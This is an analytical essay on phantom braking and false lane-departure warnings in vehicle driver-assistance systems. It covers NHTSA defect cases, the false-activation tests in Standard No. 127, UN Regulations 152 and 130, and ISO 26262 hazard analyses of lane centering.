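Some owners will certainly have misunderstood what happened, since a driver may remember a nuisance activation as braking for nothing. A dealer's failure to reproduce the braking is weak evidence either way, because if the cause is a particular shadow or steel plate, the car will brake normally on the streets around the dealership. A dealer who calls the braking normal may be right that nothing is broken, but under ISO 21448 a system can be unsafe even when nothing is broken.

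Volkswagen has more difficulty explaining the difference between its own models. NHTSA found that the 2019 Atlas had the highest rate of reports among comparable Volkswagens, while the 2018 Atlas was in line with them. On the agency's figures, the rate was about 139 per 100,000 for 2018 cars and 185 for 2019 cars. Owners of the 2018 model had presumably read much the same manual and understood Front Assist no better, so misunderstanding cannot easily explain the higher rate for 2019 cars. That rate is only a third higher, though, and the comparison is based on 187 reports for the 2019 model and 77 for the 2018 one. Narrowing the case to 2019 cars also excluded one of the two crashes and half of the injury reports.

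The trucks allow a better comparison because Daimler sold the same models in the same years with either its own AEB system, Detroit Assurance, or Wabco's OnGuard. NHTSA found that the three versions of Detroit Assurance had similar claim rates and that OnGuard's was significantly lower. The trucks, roads and publicity were broadly the same, so the obvious difference is the braking system. Fleets that chose OnGuard might also differ in how readily they complain, but that seems unlikely to produce a large gap. The comparison does not show whether OnGuard's lower claim rate comes with more missed hazards, and NHTSA published no figures on that.

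Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by 5 mph. On the calculation above, that leaves the driver behind with about 3 metres less room, and very few such events should end in a crash. The claim is compatible with 24 crashes, because people seldom report a short dip in speed, so the reports over-represent the worst events. If 990 of a thousand false activations slow a truck by 5 mph, the risk comes mostly from the other ten, and depends on how long they last and whether the truck stops. According to NHTSA, the system may misidentify an object and command the truck to stop.

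### Shadows, missing radar and other suspected causes

Many Tesla complaints describe braking on fast roads in sunshine, with shadows on the surface. Shadows are a plausible cause, because a dark patch with a sharp edge can resemble an object in a camera image. But drivers also use cruise control most on fast roads, often in good weather, so complaints would be common in those conditions even if shadows had no effect. Testing whether shadows cause the braking would require knowing how often the same cars crossed similar shadows without braking.

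The other suspected cause is a change in sensors. In mid-2021, Tesla switched from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone. NHTSA cautiously describes a match in timing, stating that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with the transition". The change may have caused false braking by removing a check on the camera. A shadow returns no radar echo, so a system that requires both sensors to agree will ignore it. Removing the radar also removed the radar's own false alarms.

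Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 to address the unexpected slowing. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may have worked, but the count could also have fallen because press interest faded, or because owners got used to the behaviour or stopped using cruise control where it happened. The notice does not distinguish between these explanations.

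NHTSA has published no cause for the AEB cases, but the questions in its letter to Honda suggest what its engineers suspected. The agency asked about overpasses, construction plates, debris and traffic cones near each incident, misaligned sensors, and interference from other cars' radars. It also asked how the software identifies "false target tracks" and requested any requirement Honda had set for the false positive rate, including the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold moves. With that curve, the agency could see how many more hazards the system would have missed if Honda had reduced false braking.

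### Where the cases stood in late 2026

Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported the end of the Tesla case on 2 July, more than four years after it began. NHTSA added that closing the case does not rule out a safety defect, and that the agency may act again.

None of the four AEB cases has led to a recall. The CR-V and Accord analysis has been running since April 2024 and the Atlas analysis since December 2024, and neither has a published outcome. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, an entry on the complaints website CarComplaints, lists the Insight and Passport case as pending.

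*Honda System Not 'Perfect,' But Also Not Defective, Jury Told* (Varona, 2026) describes a class action over 2017 to 2019 Honda CR-Vs and 2018 to 2020 Accords, heard by a federal jury in California on behalf of more than 100,000 drivers. Honda argued that no system can be perfect, that an imperfect one still helps to prevent rear-end collisions and that the owner's manuals warn of its limits. *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial* adds that some owners had stopped driving their cars although they could switch the braking system off with a button. That is a fair point about the owners' losses, but switching the system off also means missing every hazard it would have caught.

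Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026) reported that the jury rejected the contract claims of the California and New York owners but deadlocked on a California consumer protection claim. The verdict has little bearing on NHTSA's question, because a jury can decide whether Honda broke its contract with buyers without deciding whether the braking creates an unreasonable risk for the people in the car behind.

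In the truck case, NHTSA asked Daimler in April 2026 for data on the false activations, with answers due on 8 June (*Information Request ID EA25006-01*, 2026). On 27 May, the agency gave the company more time for some of the answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA25006-01*, 2026).

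## The US braking standard: one rule that tests for both errors

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 sets the performance a new car must have before it goes on sale, whereas a defect investigation starts only after problems appear on the road. NHTSA adopted the standard in May 2024, as a 2021 infrastructure law required. It covers passenger cars, SUVs, vans and pickups weighing up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) fully loaded. Carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply, although the agency proposed in November 2026 to give them two more years.

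Nearly all new vehicles in that weight range already have AEB, IIHS reported in December 2026, so the standard matters mostly because it sets how well the systems must work. The carmakers' 2016 pledge let a car hit the target as long as it slowed enough first. Standard No. 127 requires the car to avoid the target entirely, and to drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard.

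### What a car must not hit

*Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires every car to have a system that brakes automatically when a collision is imminent. The system must work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h (90 mph) for a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h (45 mph) for a pedestrian. Track tests cover part of these speed ranges.

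| What is in the car's path | Speed of the car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 10 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 km/h, or 70 to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Vehicle 12 to 40 m ahead that brakes at 0.3 to 0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h, with and without the driver braking | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h | Day and dark |
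| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h | Day |
| Child stepping out from behind two parked cars | 10 to 50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10 to 55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the lane, away from the car | 10 to 65 km/h | Day and dark |

In these tests, a robot presses the brake pedal one second after the car's collision warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (about 4 metres per second squared), and the car must supply any further braking needed to avoid contact. In the dark tests, the light on the road may not exceed 0.2 lux, roughly that of a full moon, and NHTSA tests low beams and high beams separately. A car fails if it makes contact in any run.

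Above 100 km/h the standard requires AEB to operate but sets no test. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US carmakers' association, asked NHTSA to define "operate" and "imminent". NHTSA (2024) refused in its reply to several petitions against the rule and left "imminent" to its plain meaning. It also confirmed that the track tests do not assess when a car starts to brake. A system that braked hard much too early would pass every test in the table, so the only check on unnecessary braking is the two tests for false activation.

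### The steel plate and the gap

In the first of these, testers lay a steel plate flat in the middle of the car's path, with its long side along the lane. The plate measures 2.4 by 3.7 metres and is 25 millimetres thick, like the ones road crews put over trenches. The car approaches it at 80 km/h in daylight. In the other test, the car drives at the same speed between two stationary dummy cars, placed side by side with 4.5 metres between their nearest front wheels. The gap is a little wider than a lane.

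Testers run each scene with and without the robot driver braking. In the braking runs, the robot releases the accelerator no later than 2.1 seconds before the car would reach the plate or the dummy cars, and presses the brake at 1.1 seconds, when the car is about 24 metres away. These runs check for false activation of another AEB function, which strengthens the braking of a driver who is not braking hard enough. This function should not turn moderate braking for a bumpy plate into an emergency stop.

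The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more (2.45 metres per second squared) to what the driver's braking alone would produce. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, asked for a limit of zero, saying that passengers notice 0.25 g and that it could confuse or distract the driver. NHTSA's 2024 rule document, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, keeps the limit on the grounds that very light braking is hard to tell apart from wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and is unlikely to cause a crash.

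The second reason is sound when the braking is brief. A car that slows at just under 0.25 g for two seconds loses about 18 km/h. A driver following one second behind at 80 km/h has a gap of 22 metres. If that driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 5 to 6 metres. But the limit also allows much of the braking that owners complain about. The mildest slowdowns in the Tesla complaints, at about 0.15 g, would pass, though the sharpest would far exceed the limit.

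The wording covers any automatic braking, and testers may switch on adaptive cruise control. A car whose cruise control braked sharply for the plate would therefore fail, even if its AEB did not activate.

### Can two scenes stand for the open road?

Most of the industry wanted to drop both tests. The Automotive Safety Council, a suppliers' group, pointed out that Euro NCAP has no false activation test because a manufacturer could program a car to pass any particular one. It added that current sensors are less prone to the errors these tests are designed to detect. Volkswagen and Hyundai doubted that the scenes resemble real driving. The Alliance and the suppliers' association MEMA argued that two scenes add to the cost of testing and reveal little about how often a car will brake unnecessarily on the road. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, Consumer Reports and Humanetics, which makes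 test dummies, supported the tests.

NHTSA accepted much of the criticism. It called the tests a baseline and "by no means comprehensive", but did not see its inability to test everything as a reason to drop them. Trench plates had caused problems for some sensing technologies, and city drivers pass between parked cars every day. A permanent test would stop old weaknesses from coming back in new designs. The agency noted that MEMA and the Alliance had not proposed any better scenes.

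That is a reasonable defence of having the tests, but they can catch only frequent errors. A car that brakes hard for one plate in twenty, a rate that would be intolerable on the road, still has about a 90% chance of completing two runs without doing so.

The test conditions also leave out most of the circumstances that have caused or are suspected of causing false braking. The track must be dry, with a slope of no more than 1%, which excludes Lakomicki's manhole cover at the foot of a steep ramp. The car may not pass under a bridge, sign or gantry, and nothing but the test objects may stand within 7.4 metres of its path, which also rules out rows of posts. Testers may not drive towards or away from a low sun. These rules make the results repeatable, which a legal test requires. In the terms of ISO 21448, the two scenes check two known triggering conditions and do not cover unknown ones.

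### How UN Regulation No. 152 differs

The international rule on AEB for cars, UN Regulation No. 152, also combines braking tests with tests for "false reactions". NHTSA describes the UN rule's pass-through scene as similar to the American one. The UN rule adds scenes on a curved road and in a turn, and Porsche asked NHTSA to adopt the same set. NHTSA agreed that the extra scenes are relevant to real driving but kept its own two, reasoning that a regulation cannot test every situation.

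That answer is weak, because Honda had raised almost exactly this problem. It described a road that bends to the left with a car parked on the right. For a moment the parked car is straight ahead, and a system that has to brake early might brake for it. NHTSA replied that a car with good enough technology can detect the shape of the road. That may well be true, but the US standard doesn't test for it.

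Regulation No. 152 checks for false braking in more kinds of scene than the American standard does, but it is somewhat more lenient about missed or late braking. It allows contact at low speed in some tests, and a recent revision lets testers repeat some failed runs. NHTSA, which is not a party to the agreement behind the Regulation, declined to copy these allowances because they would reduce safety.

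### Paperwork or recordings instead of tests

One of two replacements NHTSA considered for the false activation tests would have had carmakers keep documents showing that they had followed standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to address false braking. Volkswagen supported this, arguing that false positives are best addressed during development, and the supplier ZF agreed. Mitsubishi objected that nobody can predict and document every false-positive scenario. FCA, the American arm of Stellantis, said a safety standard should test the vehicle itself, regardless of how the company developed it. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety and Consumer Reports wanted documents only as a supplement to testing.

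The other replacement was to make cars record significant AEB activations, for example any that cut the speed by more than 20 km/h. IIHS and the NTSB supported this, and the NTSB warned that without such data it is extremely hard to tell after a crash whether the system had been active. Bosch replied that a recorder cannot determine whether a system's decision was reasonable. Volkswagen said that judging an activation would usually require camera footage, which most current cars cannot process and store. Others worried about privacy.

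NHTSA adopted neither idea. It thought the documents would be useful, but noted that it can demand them in an investigation, along with any data carmakers already collect. It left recording for a possible later revision of its rules on event data recorders, the devices that store a few seconds of data around a crash.

Recording hard activations seems to have been the option that best fit the problem. The tests show whether a car brakes for a plate. A record of every hard activation in ordinary driving would give a rate per kilometre, which complaint counts cannot, even if only a sample of the events included enough sensor data to judge whether the braking was warranted. Volkswagen's objection about storage was a real obstacle in 2024, but it applies less to keeping sensor data for a sample than for every event.

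### The carmakers' case against "no contact"

Commenters on the proposed rule, and later the Alliance, Toyota and Volkswagen in their 2024 petitions, argued that a ban on any contact at these speeds would cause more unexpected braking. At higher speeds, AEB has to start braking while an attentive driver could still swerve. At 80 km/h, the driver could still do so for about half a second after braking has to start. Toyota said no system can be designed to predict what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who often change course to get out of the way.

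The Alliance added a simulation of the test in which a child steps out from behind parked cars. One version of that test requires a car to respond within 0.35 seconds, which is faster than a human driver behind it could react. The Alliance accused the agency of making no attempt to quantify the risk.

The rule against any failed run strengthens the argument. The Alliance cited NHTSA research on three vehicles in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds in time to collision. A car that needs every metre to stop from 80 km/h, and brakes 0.15 seconds late, hits the target at about 26 km/h. Carmakers must therefore aim to brake earlier than necessary on average. The standard also sets no limit on the number of runs, and a car that fails one run in 100 has only a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. The petitioners asked for a more forgiving test, such as five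 successes out of seven, but a car that hit the target one time in ten would pass that test 97% of the time.

NHTSA called the warnings about false positives largely speculative. The petitioners had supplied no data on how much more often cars would brake falsely, and the agency knew of no source for such data. Its cost-benefit analysis assumed that cars would brake falsely as often as current cars do. NHTSA acknowledged that the estimated benefits would be smaller without that assumption. But they were 17 to 21 times the costs, so the agency thought false braking was unlikely to make the costs exceed the benefits.

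The Honda complaints allow a rough estimate of how much false braking could increase before it outweighed the injuries the standard prevents. The 93 incidents with injuries occurred among about 3 million CR-Vs and Accords. If those cars had been on the road for four years on average, the same rate across 250 million vehicles would mean about 1,900 incidents a year. NHTSA expects the standard to prevent 24,321 injuries and at least 362 deaths a year. False braking would have to become about 14 times as common to cancel the injuries prevented. But if owners reported only one such incident in ten, it would have to become little more than twice as common. Honda's rate may be higher than average, since it drew an investigation, and many of the injuries are probably minor. The agency's conclusion looks right, but it is less certain than a ratio of 17 to 1 suggests.

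The standard's effect on false braking depends on how carmakers meet it. If they keep their present sensors and software and brake on weaker evidence, false braking will rise, as the petitioners say. If perception improves, both false braking and missed hazards can fall. NHTSA expects perception to improve. It estimated that nearly all cars would need only better software, and that about 5% would need an added radar. None of the six model year 2023 cars it tested had been designed for the standard, but one avoided contact at least once in every scenario. That car, which cost less than the average new car, failed only in the hardest scenario, where it touched the vehicle ahead in three of five runs, at about 5 km/h or less. Nobody reported how often it brakes falsely on the road, so the tests don't show whether a car can meet the standard without more false braking.

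#### Would a gentle bump help?

Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to tolerate contact at up to 10 km/h, partly to reduce false positives. But a car that may hit the target at 10 km/h can start braking only half a metre later than one that must avoid contact, which is about 0.02 seconds at 80 km/h. That gives the software almost no extra time to determine whether to brake.

NHTSA estimated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would also lead to one more death, three more serious injuries and 2,192 more minor ones each year, losing 4.9% of the benefit of pedestrian braking. An earlier proposal from the Alliance would have given the system more time. It allowed contact with pedestrians at up to 25 km/h when the car started above 30 km/h, which gives about 0.18 seconds at 60 km/h. The Alliance put the risk of serious injury at that contact speed well below 10%. NHTSA answered that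 hitting a person is unacceptable at any speed.

#### Leaving the rest to recalls

NHTSA relies on its power to act against defects to deal with false braking that the two tests don't catch. The Alliance thought this unfair, because carmakers would face recalls for a side effect of obeying the rule. It compared the situation to early airbags, which injured people because they inflated as forcefully as the standard required. The agency dealt with that problem by changing the standard. NHTSA replied that no test requires a car to brake when there is no hazard. It considers false braking an engineering failure, closer to an airbag inflator that bursts. It added that it can consider the particular circumstances in a defect case, which a fixed test doesn't allow, and that manufacturers have already recalled cars for unexpected AEB activation.

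The comparison with airbags is loose, but the defect process is slow, and the Honda CR-V and Accord case is in its fifth year. Owners of those cars can switch the system off while they wait. Under Standard No. 127, a carmaker may not fit a switch for turning AEB off, except in police vehicles, although AEB may shut down in a towing mode or when another system would interfere with it. The Alliance asked for an off switch and NHTSA refused. The ban protects people from drivers who would disable a useful system out of annoyance, but it also means that a driver whose car keeps braking for shadows can only take it to the dealer.

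### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025. The court has not ruled. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the US law firm Nelson Mullins, the Department of Transportation told the court in March 2026 that it was preparing to extend the deadline by two years, and the case remained on hold.

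NHTSA's proposal of 24 November 2026 would give large carmakers until 1 September 2031 to comply, and small manufacturers and companies that finish or alter vehicles a year longer. It would also clarify how far the test speeds may vary and set a procedure for checking that a car detects faults in its own AEB. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, explained that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected", and the agency cited its preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars. In 2024 the agency had been much more hopeful, citing IIHS figures in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run at 70 km/h rose from 10% in model year 2023 to 56% in model year 2024. Both statements can be true, because the standard goes up to 80 km/h without help from the driver and includes pedestrians in the dark.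 Only 12 of 114 model year 2023 systems had avoided the pedestrian dummy in every IIHS test in the dark.

The agency is also asking for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking, with 60 days for comments after publication. It turned the petitions down in 2024 partly because nobody had such data. Carmakers are the most likely to have it, from their test fleets and the activations their cars already log. The dispute could be decided on evidence if they submit curves showing how false alarms rise as a system is tuned to pass the no-contact tests, but simulations alone would leave NHTSA with roughly the same evidence it had two years ago.

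Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group, an alliance of consumer, medical and safety organisations and insurers, finds it remarkable that the industry could not comply in the three years left, given that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. It also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the deployment of self-driving cars, which also use automatic braking. It opposes weakening any of the rule's provisions.

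The 90% figure is weak evidence here because it counts cars that have AEB, while the deadline concerns cars that can pass much harder tests. The deaths that waiting could cause are a better argument. NHTSA estimates that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year, so two years' worth of cars built to the old level could mean about 700 more deaths over the time they are on the road. The true figure is probably lower, since the agency expected many models to meet the standard early. To outweigh those deaths, carmakers would have to show that cars rushed out for 2029 would brake falsely often enough to do comparable harm, and so far they have not.

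## Lane departure warning, and what changes when the car steers

Lane departure warning (LDW) can neither brake nor steer, so a false alarm cannot itself put the car in danger as false braking can. But the crashes it addresses kill far more people than the rear-end collisions that AEB mainly addresses. In a notice about its consumer rating programme, NHTSA (2022) counted an average of 14,844 deaths a year between 2011 and 2015 in US crashes relevant to lane systems, such as those in which a car ran off the road or crossed into oncoming traffic. These were 44% of all road deaths, compared with 3.8% for rear-end crashes. A missed warning can therefore be serious, and false warnings do harm mainly by leading drivers to ignore real ones or switch the system off.

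### Lines the camera misses, and lines that are not there

An LDW system can warn only about a line that it has detected. NHTSA lists faded, worn and missing markings, markings under water, road works, rain and unmarked junctions among the conditions that can degrade its performance. Snow can hide the markings. A low sun can wash out the camera image, and NHTSA's *Lane Departure Warning System Confirmation Test and Lane Keeping Support Performance Documentation* (2013), the test procedure behind the agency's ratings, forbids test drives towards the sun when it is 15 degrees or less above the horizon. The procedure describes raised markers, the small domes and reflectors that replace painted lines on many roads in California and the southern United States, as probably the hardest markings for software to process.

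A missing edge line affects some cars more than others. According to Euro NCAP, some systems need a line on only one side of the car, while others need a distinct marking on both. On a country road with a centre line but no edge line, a system that needs markings on both sides gives no warning, even if the car drifts over a centre line that the camera can detect.

False warnings come from road features that look like lane lines. According to NHTSA, tar seams that reflect sunlight or lie under water can make warnings unreliable. Road works often leave old markings half visible beside the temporary ones, and the software may track the wrong set.

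In a nuisance warning, the line is real but the driver crosses it deliberately without signaling, for example to pass a cyclist. The software could look for other evidence of the driver's intent. The UN rule on lane departure warning allows a system to suppress the warning after any driver action that shows an intention to leave the lane, which could include a firm turn of the wheel.

### How early and how late a warning may come

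That rule is *Regulation No 130* (2014), issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and it covers buses and lorries, not cars. The figures below come from its original text, in force since July 2013. A later revision, WP.29's *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments to UN Regulation No. 130* (2024), went before the UN's vehicle forum in March 2024. NHTSA's test covers cars and other light vehicles, and a car that passes gets a recommendation on the agency's website.

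| | UN Regulation No. 130 | NHTSA's test |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 65 km/h | 72 km/h |
| Speed of sideways drift | 0.1 to 0.8 metres per second | 0.5 metres per second |
| Earliest warning | No limit | 0.75 m before the tyre reaches the line |
| Latest warning | 0.3 m beyond the line's outer edge | 0.3 m beyond the line's inner edge |
| Markings | One country's pattern, in good condition | Solid white, dashed yellow and raised markers, in very good condition |
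| Runs | Two drift speeds to each side | Five for each marking and side, 30 in total |

At NHTSA's drift speed, the permitted warning window lasts 2.1 seconds, from 1.5 seconds before the tyre reaches the line to 0.6 seconds after. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.95 metres of room on each side, so a system that warned at the early limit of 0.75 metres would sound whenever the driver wandered 20 centimetres off centre. In 2015 NHTSA proposed giving drivers more room by moving the early limit to 0.3 metres before the line, but the test it described in 2022 still included the old limit.

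A late warning may not leave the driver enough time to correct a drift. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a Volpe Center study for NHTSA, cites research in which inattentive drivers took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a sound or vibration. If the alert comes 0.3 metres beyond the line, a car drifting at half a metre per second is 0.65 metres over the line before the driver begins to correct it. On a narrow road, that may already put the car on the verge or in front of an oncoming car. With an alert at the early limit, the driver would start steering while the tyre was still 0.4 metres inside the lane.

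Drivers have even less time at higher speeds. A car that leaves its lane at the same angle at 110 km/h drifts sideways at about 0.76 metres per second, so it moves about 50% farther while the driver reacts than it would at 72 km/h. NHTSA defends its 72 km/h test speed on the grounds that about 40% of deaths in road departure crashes occur where the speed limit is 72 km/h or less, but many of these drivers were speeding. In the minority of fatal road departure crashes with a recorded travel speed, only about 6% happened at 72 km/h or below.

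NHTSA's pass mark for lane departure warning is lenient. A system must warn inside the window in three of five runs for each combination of marking and side, and in 20 of the 30 runs overall. It can therefore pass even if it warns at the wrong time, or not at all, in a third of runs on a dry track with near-perfect lines. An AEB system fails Standard No. 127 if the car makes contact even once, but that standard is a legal minimum, whereas passing the LDW test only earns a recommendation.

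Drivers can adjust the warning distance on some vehicles. The UN test uses the setting that warns latest. NHTSA requires only one setting to meet its criteria, so a car can pass NHTSA's test on a setting its owner never uses.

Neither procedure tests for false warnings. In 2015 NHTSA asked whether to add such a test. Honda said that carmakers already have to limit false alarms to sell cars. Mobileye said that it would be hard to reproduce the exact conditions, especially the weather, at different test sites, and Bosch doubted that specialised tests would represent real driving. NHTSA dropped the idea, citing these problems and a lack of supporting data, but it kept two false activation tests in the AEB rule despite similar objections. This difference is defensible because testers can lay a steel plate on any track but can't easily recreate a wet tar seam in evening sun, and because a false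 warning does far less harm than false braking.

MTS, a maker of test equipment, suggested checking whether the system tells the driver when it can no longer give warnings. This would address missed hazards, because an LDW system can be silent both when the car is in its lane and when the camera has lost the lines. The UN regulation specifies what a signal for temporary unavailability must look like but doesn't require one.

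### How an unneeded beep leads to a missed hazard

A false beep does not change the car's motion, so under ISO 26262 its severity is S0 and it gets no ASIL, the standard's safety grade. A missing warning also gets none if the analyst accepts the argument made for missed braking, that the driver is no worse off than without the system.

The ratings are based on single events, but the harm from unneeded warnings builds up over many. A hypothetical driver who covers 20,000 km a year and deliberately crosses a lane marking 2,000 times, failing to signal one time in ten, would get 200 nuisance warnings. If tar seams and old markings caused a false warning every 400 km, they would add 50 more. If the driver also drifted out of the lane unawares ten times and was warned each time, about 4% of the year's 260 warnings would be useful.

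In the earlier example of a year's driving with AEB, the share of justified brakings was about as low, but the car braked falsely only about twice, too seldom for the driver to form a habit. Five lane warnings a week are enough for a driver to learn that the beep usually means nothing. If lane warnings work like the collision warnings in Lees and Lee's simulator, where random alarms put drivers off and understandable ones did not, the 50 warnings at tar seams may do more damage per warning than the 200 at real lines.

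Drivers can also switch the system off, which turns every later drift into a missed hazard. NHTSA cites several studies in which drivers did so because the alerts came too often. The crash reduction across all equipped cars is roughly

benefit = *u* × *e*

where *u* is the share of driving done with the system on and *e* is the share of relevant crashes that it prevents when it is on. Designers who warn earlier to raise *e* may lower *u* by annoying people.

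A University of Michigan team measured *u* in a large field test for NHTSA, which collected data remotely from owners' cars. In cars whose LDW could only sound an alert, it was off 71% of the time (*u* = 29%). In another type of car, drivers could choose between sound and vibration. They chose vibration 90% of the time, and the system was off 38% of the time (*u* = 62%). At these rates, the sound-only system would have to be about twice as effective when switched on to prevent as many crashes as the other system. The two groups drove different cars, however, so the gap may also reflect how often each system gave needless alerts or what kind of person bought each car.

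In 2016, IIHS researchers checked the settings of nearly a thousand cars that owners had brought to dealerships. About half had their lane warning or lane keeping system on, compared with more than 90% for front crash prevention. Carmakers have redesigned many of these systems since, so the figure may be out of date.

NHTSA concluded from the Michigan data that vibration improves acceptance, but it wasn't certain that greater acceptance means fewer crashes. It declined to require a particular type of alert. Most commenters had opposed such a requirement. The Automotive Safety Council, the suppliers' group, accepted that vibration may help but said false warnings would have to fall too.

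The UN regulation differs on the off switch. Manufacturers may fit one, but the system has to come back on every time the driver starts the engine, and a warning light has to stay lit while the system is off. A driver who turns LDW off in exasperation is therefore protected again on the next trip, but a driver with a badly tuned system has to switch it off every time. Standard No. 127 bans off switches for AEB in most cars, which is easier to justify because AEB seldom activates.

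### Does it prevent crashes?

Despite all this, LDW does seem to prevent some crashes. In a 2018 study, Cicchino of IIHS compared police-reported crash rates for the same models with and without it, counting the single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes that a lane warning might prevent. After adjusting for differences between the drivers, she found 11% fewer of these crashes and 21% fewer with injuries. The unadjusted reductions were 18% and 24%, so part of the apparent benefit came from who was driving the equipped cars. Fatal crashes fell by 86% before adjustment, but there were too few deaths to adjust for driver differences, and the figure is implausibly large.

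These estimates include cars whose drivers had switched the system off. If it was on in half of the cars, as at the dealerships, an overall reduction of 11% would mean that LDW prevents roughly a fifth of the relevant crashes when it is on. That assumes that people who switch it off otherwise drive like those who don't, which nobody has established. A warning could not prevent some of the remaining crashes, because a driver who is asleep or drunk may not respond in time and a car that is already sliding will not follow the steering.

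### The same marking when the car steers

NHTSA thinks systems that steer may prevent more of the deaths. Lane keeping intervenes only when the car approaches a line, while lane centering steers continuously. According to Becker and colleagues, lane centering software uses the detected lines to plot a reference path, usually along the middle of the lane but sometimes closer to the inside of a bend. It then calculates how far the car's position and heading deviate from that path, and signals the steering system to apply enough torque to bring the car back.

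Suppose a tar seam runs along a 3.7-metre lane, one metre inside the left-hand line, and the software mistakes it for the line. The car is 1.8 metres wide and centred in the lane, so its left-hand wheels are on the seam. An LDW system registers a line crossing and beeps. The driver looks up, sees that nothing is wrong and drives on.

A lane centering system that makes the same mistake calculates that the lane is 2.7 metres wide and that its middle is half a metre further right than it really is. It steers there, which leaves 0.45 metres between the car and the right-hand line. If the seam slants to the right, the calculated middle moves with it and the car follows. The car reaches the right-hand line once the seam is 1.9 metres into the lane, unless the software rejects such a narrow lane or the driver takes over first.

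If the software misses a line, an LDW system gives no warning, which usually does no harm because the driver is steering. A lane centering system stops correcting the car's course, and if the driver has also stopped steering, the car runs wide at the next bend.

### Three ways of searching for hazards

Becker and colleagues analysed a generic lane centering system by following the early steps of ISO 26262. They used three methods, which tend to find different problems because they have different starting points.

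A hazard and operability study starts from what the system is supposed to do. As Molloy and McDermid explain, the chemical industry developed the method to analyse flows through pipework, with prompts such as "more" and "less". Becker and colleagues listed 24 functions, including detecting the left-hand marking and calculating the steering torque. They applied seven prompts to each function: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, wrong direction, not requested and locked. For the torque calculation, "more than intended" means the car steers too hard, and "locked" means it requests the same torque wherever it is in the lane. They found 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to a vehicle-level hazard.

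NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018) describes in its appendices how errors in detecting lane markings affect steering. The car steers too little if the system misses a marking. It steers too much if the system detects a marking that does not exist, detects a double or "ghost" marking, or swaps left and right. Failing to update the markings as the car moves can cause either error.

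Failure modes and effects analysis starts with individual components. For each one, analysts ask how it could fail, what the effect would be and what could cause it. For example, a short circuit or corrupted software parameters could make the torque calculation fail. Becker and colleagues found 53 failure modes and 211 possible faults that could cause them. A full analysis would also estimate how likely each cause is and how well the design would detect it, but they studied a generic system, so they had no specific design to assess.

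System-theoretic process analysis starts with the accident and works back to its possible causes. It treats the car as a control system in which harm arises because a controller gives an unsafe command or fails to give one that safety requires. The original method sorts unsafe commands into four groups, which apply equally well to warnings such as a beep.

| What is wrong with the command | Lane departure warning | Lane centering |
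|---|---|---|
| It is absent | No alert as the car drifts over a worn line | No steering into a bend |
| It is given when it should not be | An alert at a tar seam | Steering that follows the tar seam |
| It comes too early or too late | An alert while the car is well inside its lane, or after it has left | Turning in before the bend, or after the car has begun to run wide |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | An alert that continues after the driver has corrected, or ends before the driver notices | Steering that continues past the middle of the lane, or stops short of it |

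Becker and colleagues used six groups, adding commands of the wrong strength and commands that the car carries out incorrectly. They checked each command in each relevant context, since a turn to the left is safe if it brings the car back to its path and dangerous if it takes the car away. Steering can correct the car too little, by being absent, late, brief or weak, or too much, by being early, prolonged or strong. They found 48 unsafe commands and traced them to 1,005 possible causes. In one example, the software requests too much torque because it hasn't allowed for the stability control, which is also turning the car by braking the wheels on one side.

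This method treats the driver as a controller too, which the hazard and operability study did not do in the same way. The driver gives three of the six commands that Becker and colleagues examined: switching the system on, switching it off and taking the wheel back. This led them to a sixth hazard, beyond the five from the hazard and operability study, in which neither the driver nor the car is steering. They later merged it into a broader hazard about handing over control.

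The numbers depend on how the analysts define each function and interpret each prompt, and Becker and colleagues warn that their list of malfunctions is not exhaustive.

### Five hazards and their grades

The study covers only electronic malfunctions. If a working camera mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking, that error falls under ISO 21448 instead. But severity and controllability depend mostly on what the car does, whatever the cause, so the grades are still a good guide to how serious a misread marking is. They may be too low for errors caused by rain or glare, which also make the lines harder for the driver to see.

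| Hazard | Driver attentive (Levels 1 and 2) | Driver inattentive (Level 2), and Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little steering, so the car leaves its lane | B | D |
| Too much steering, so the car leaves its lane | D | D |
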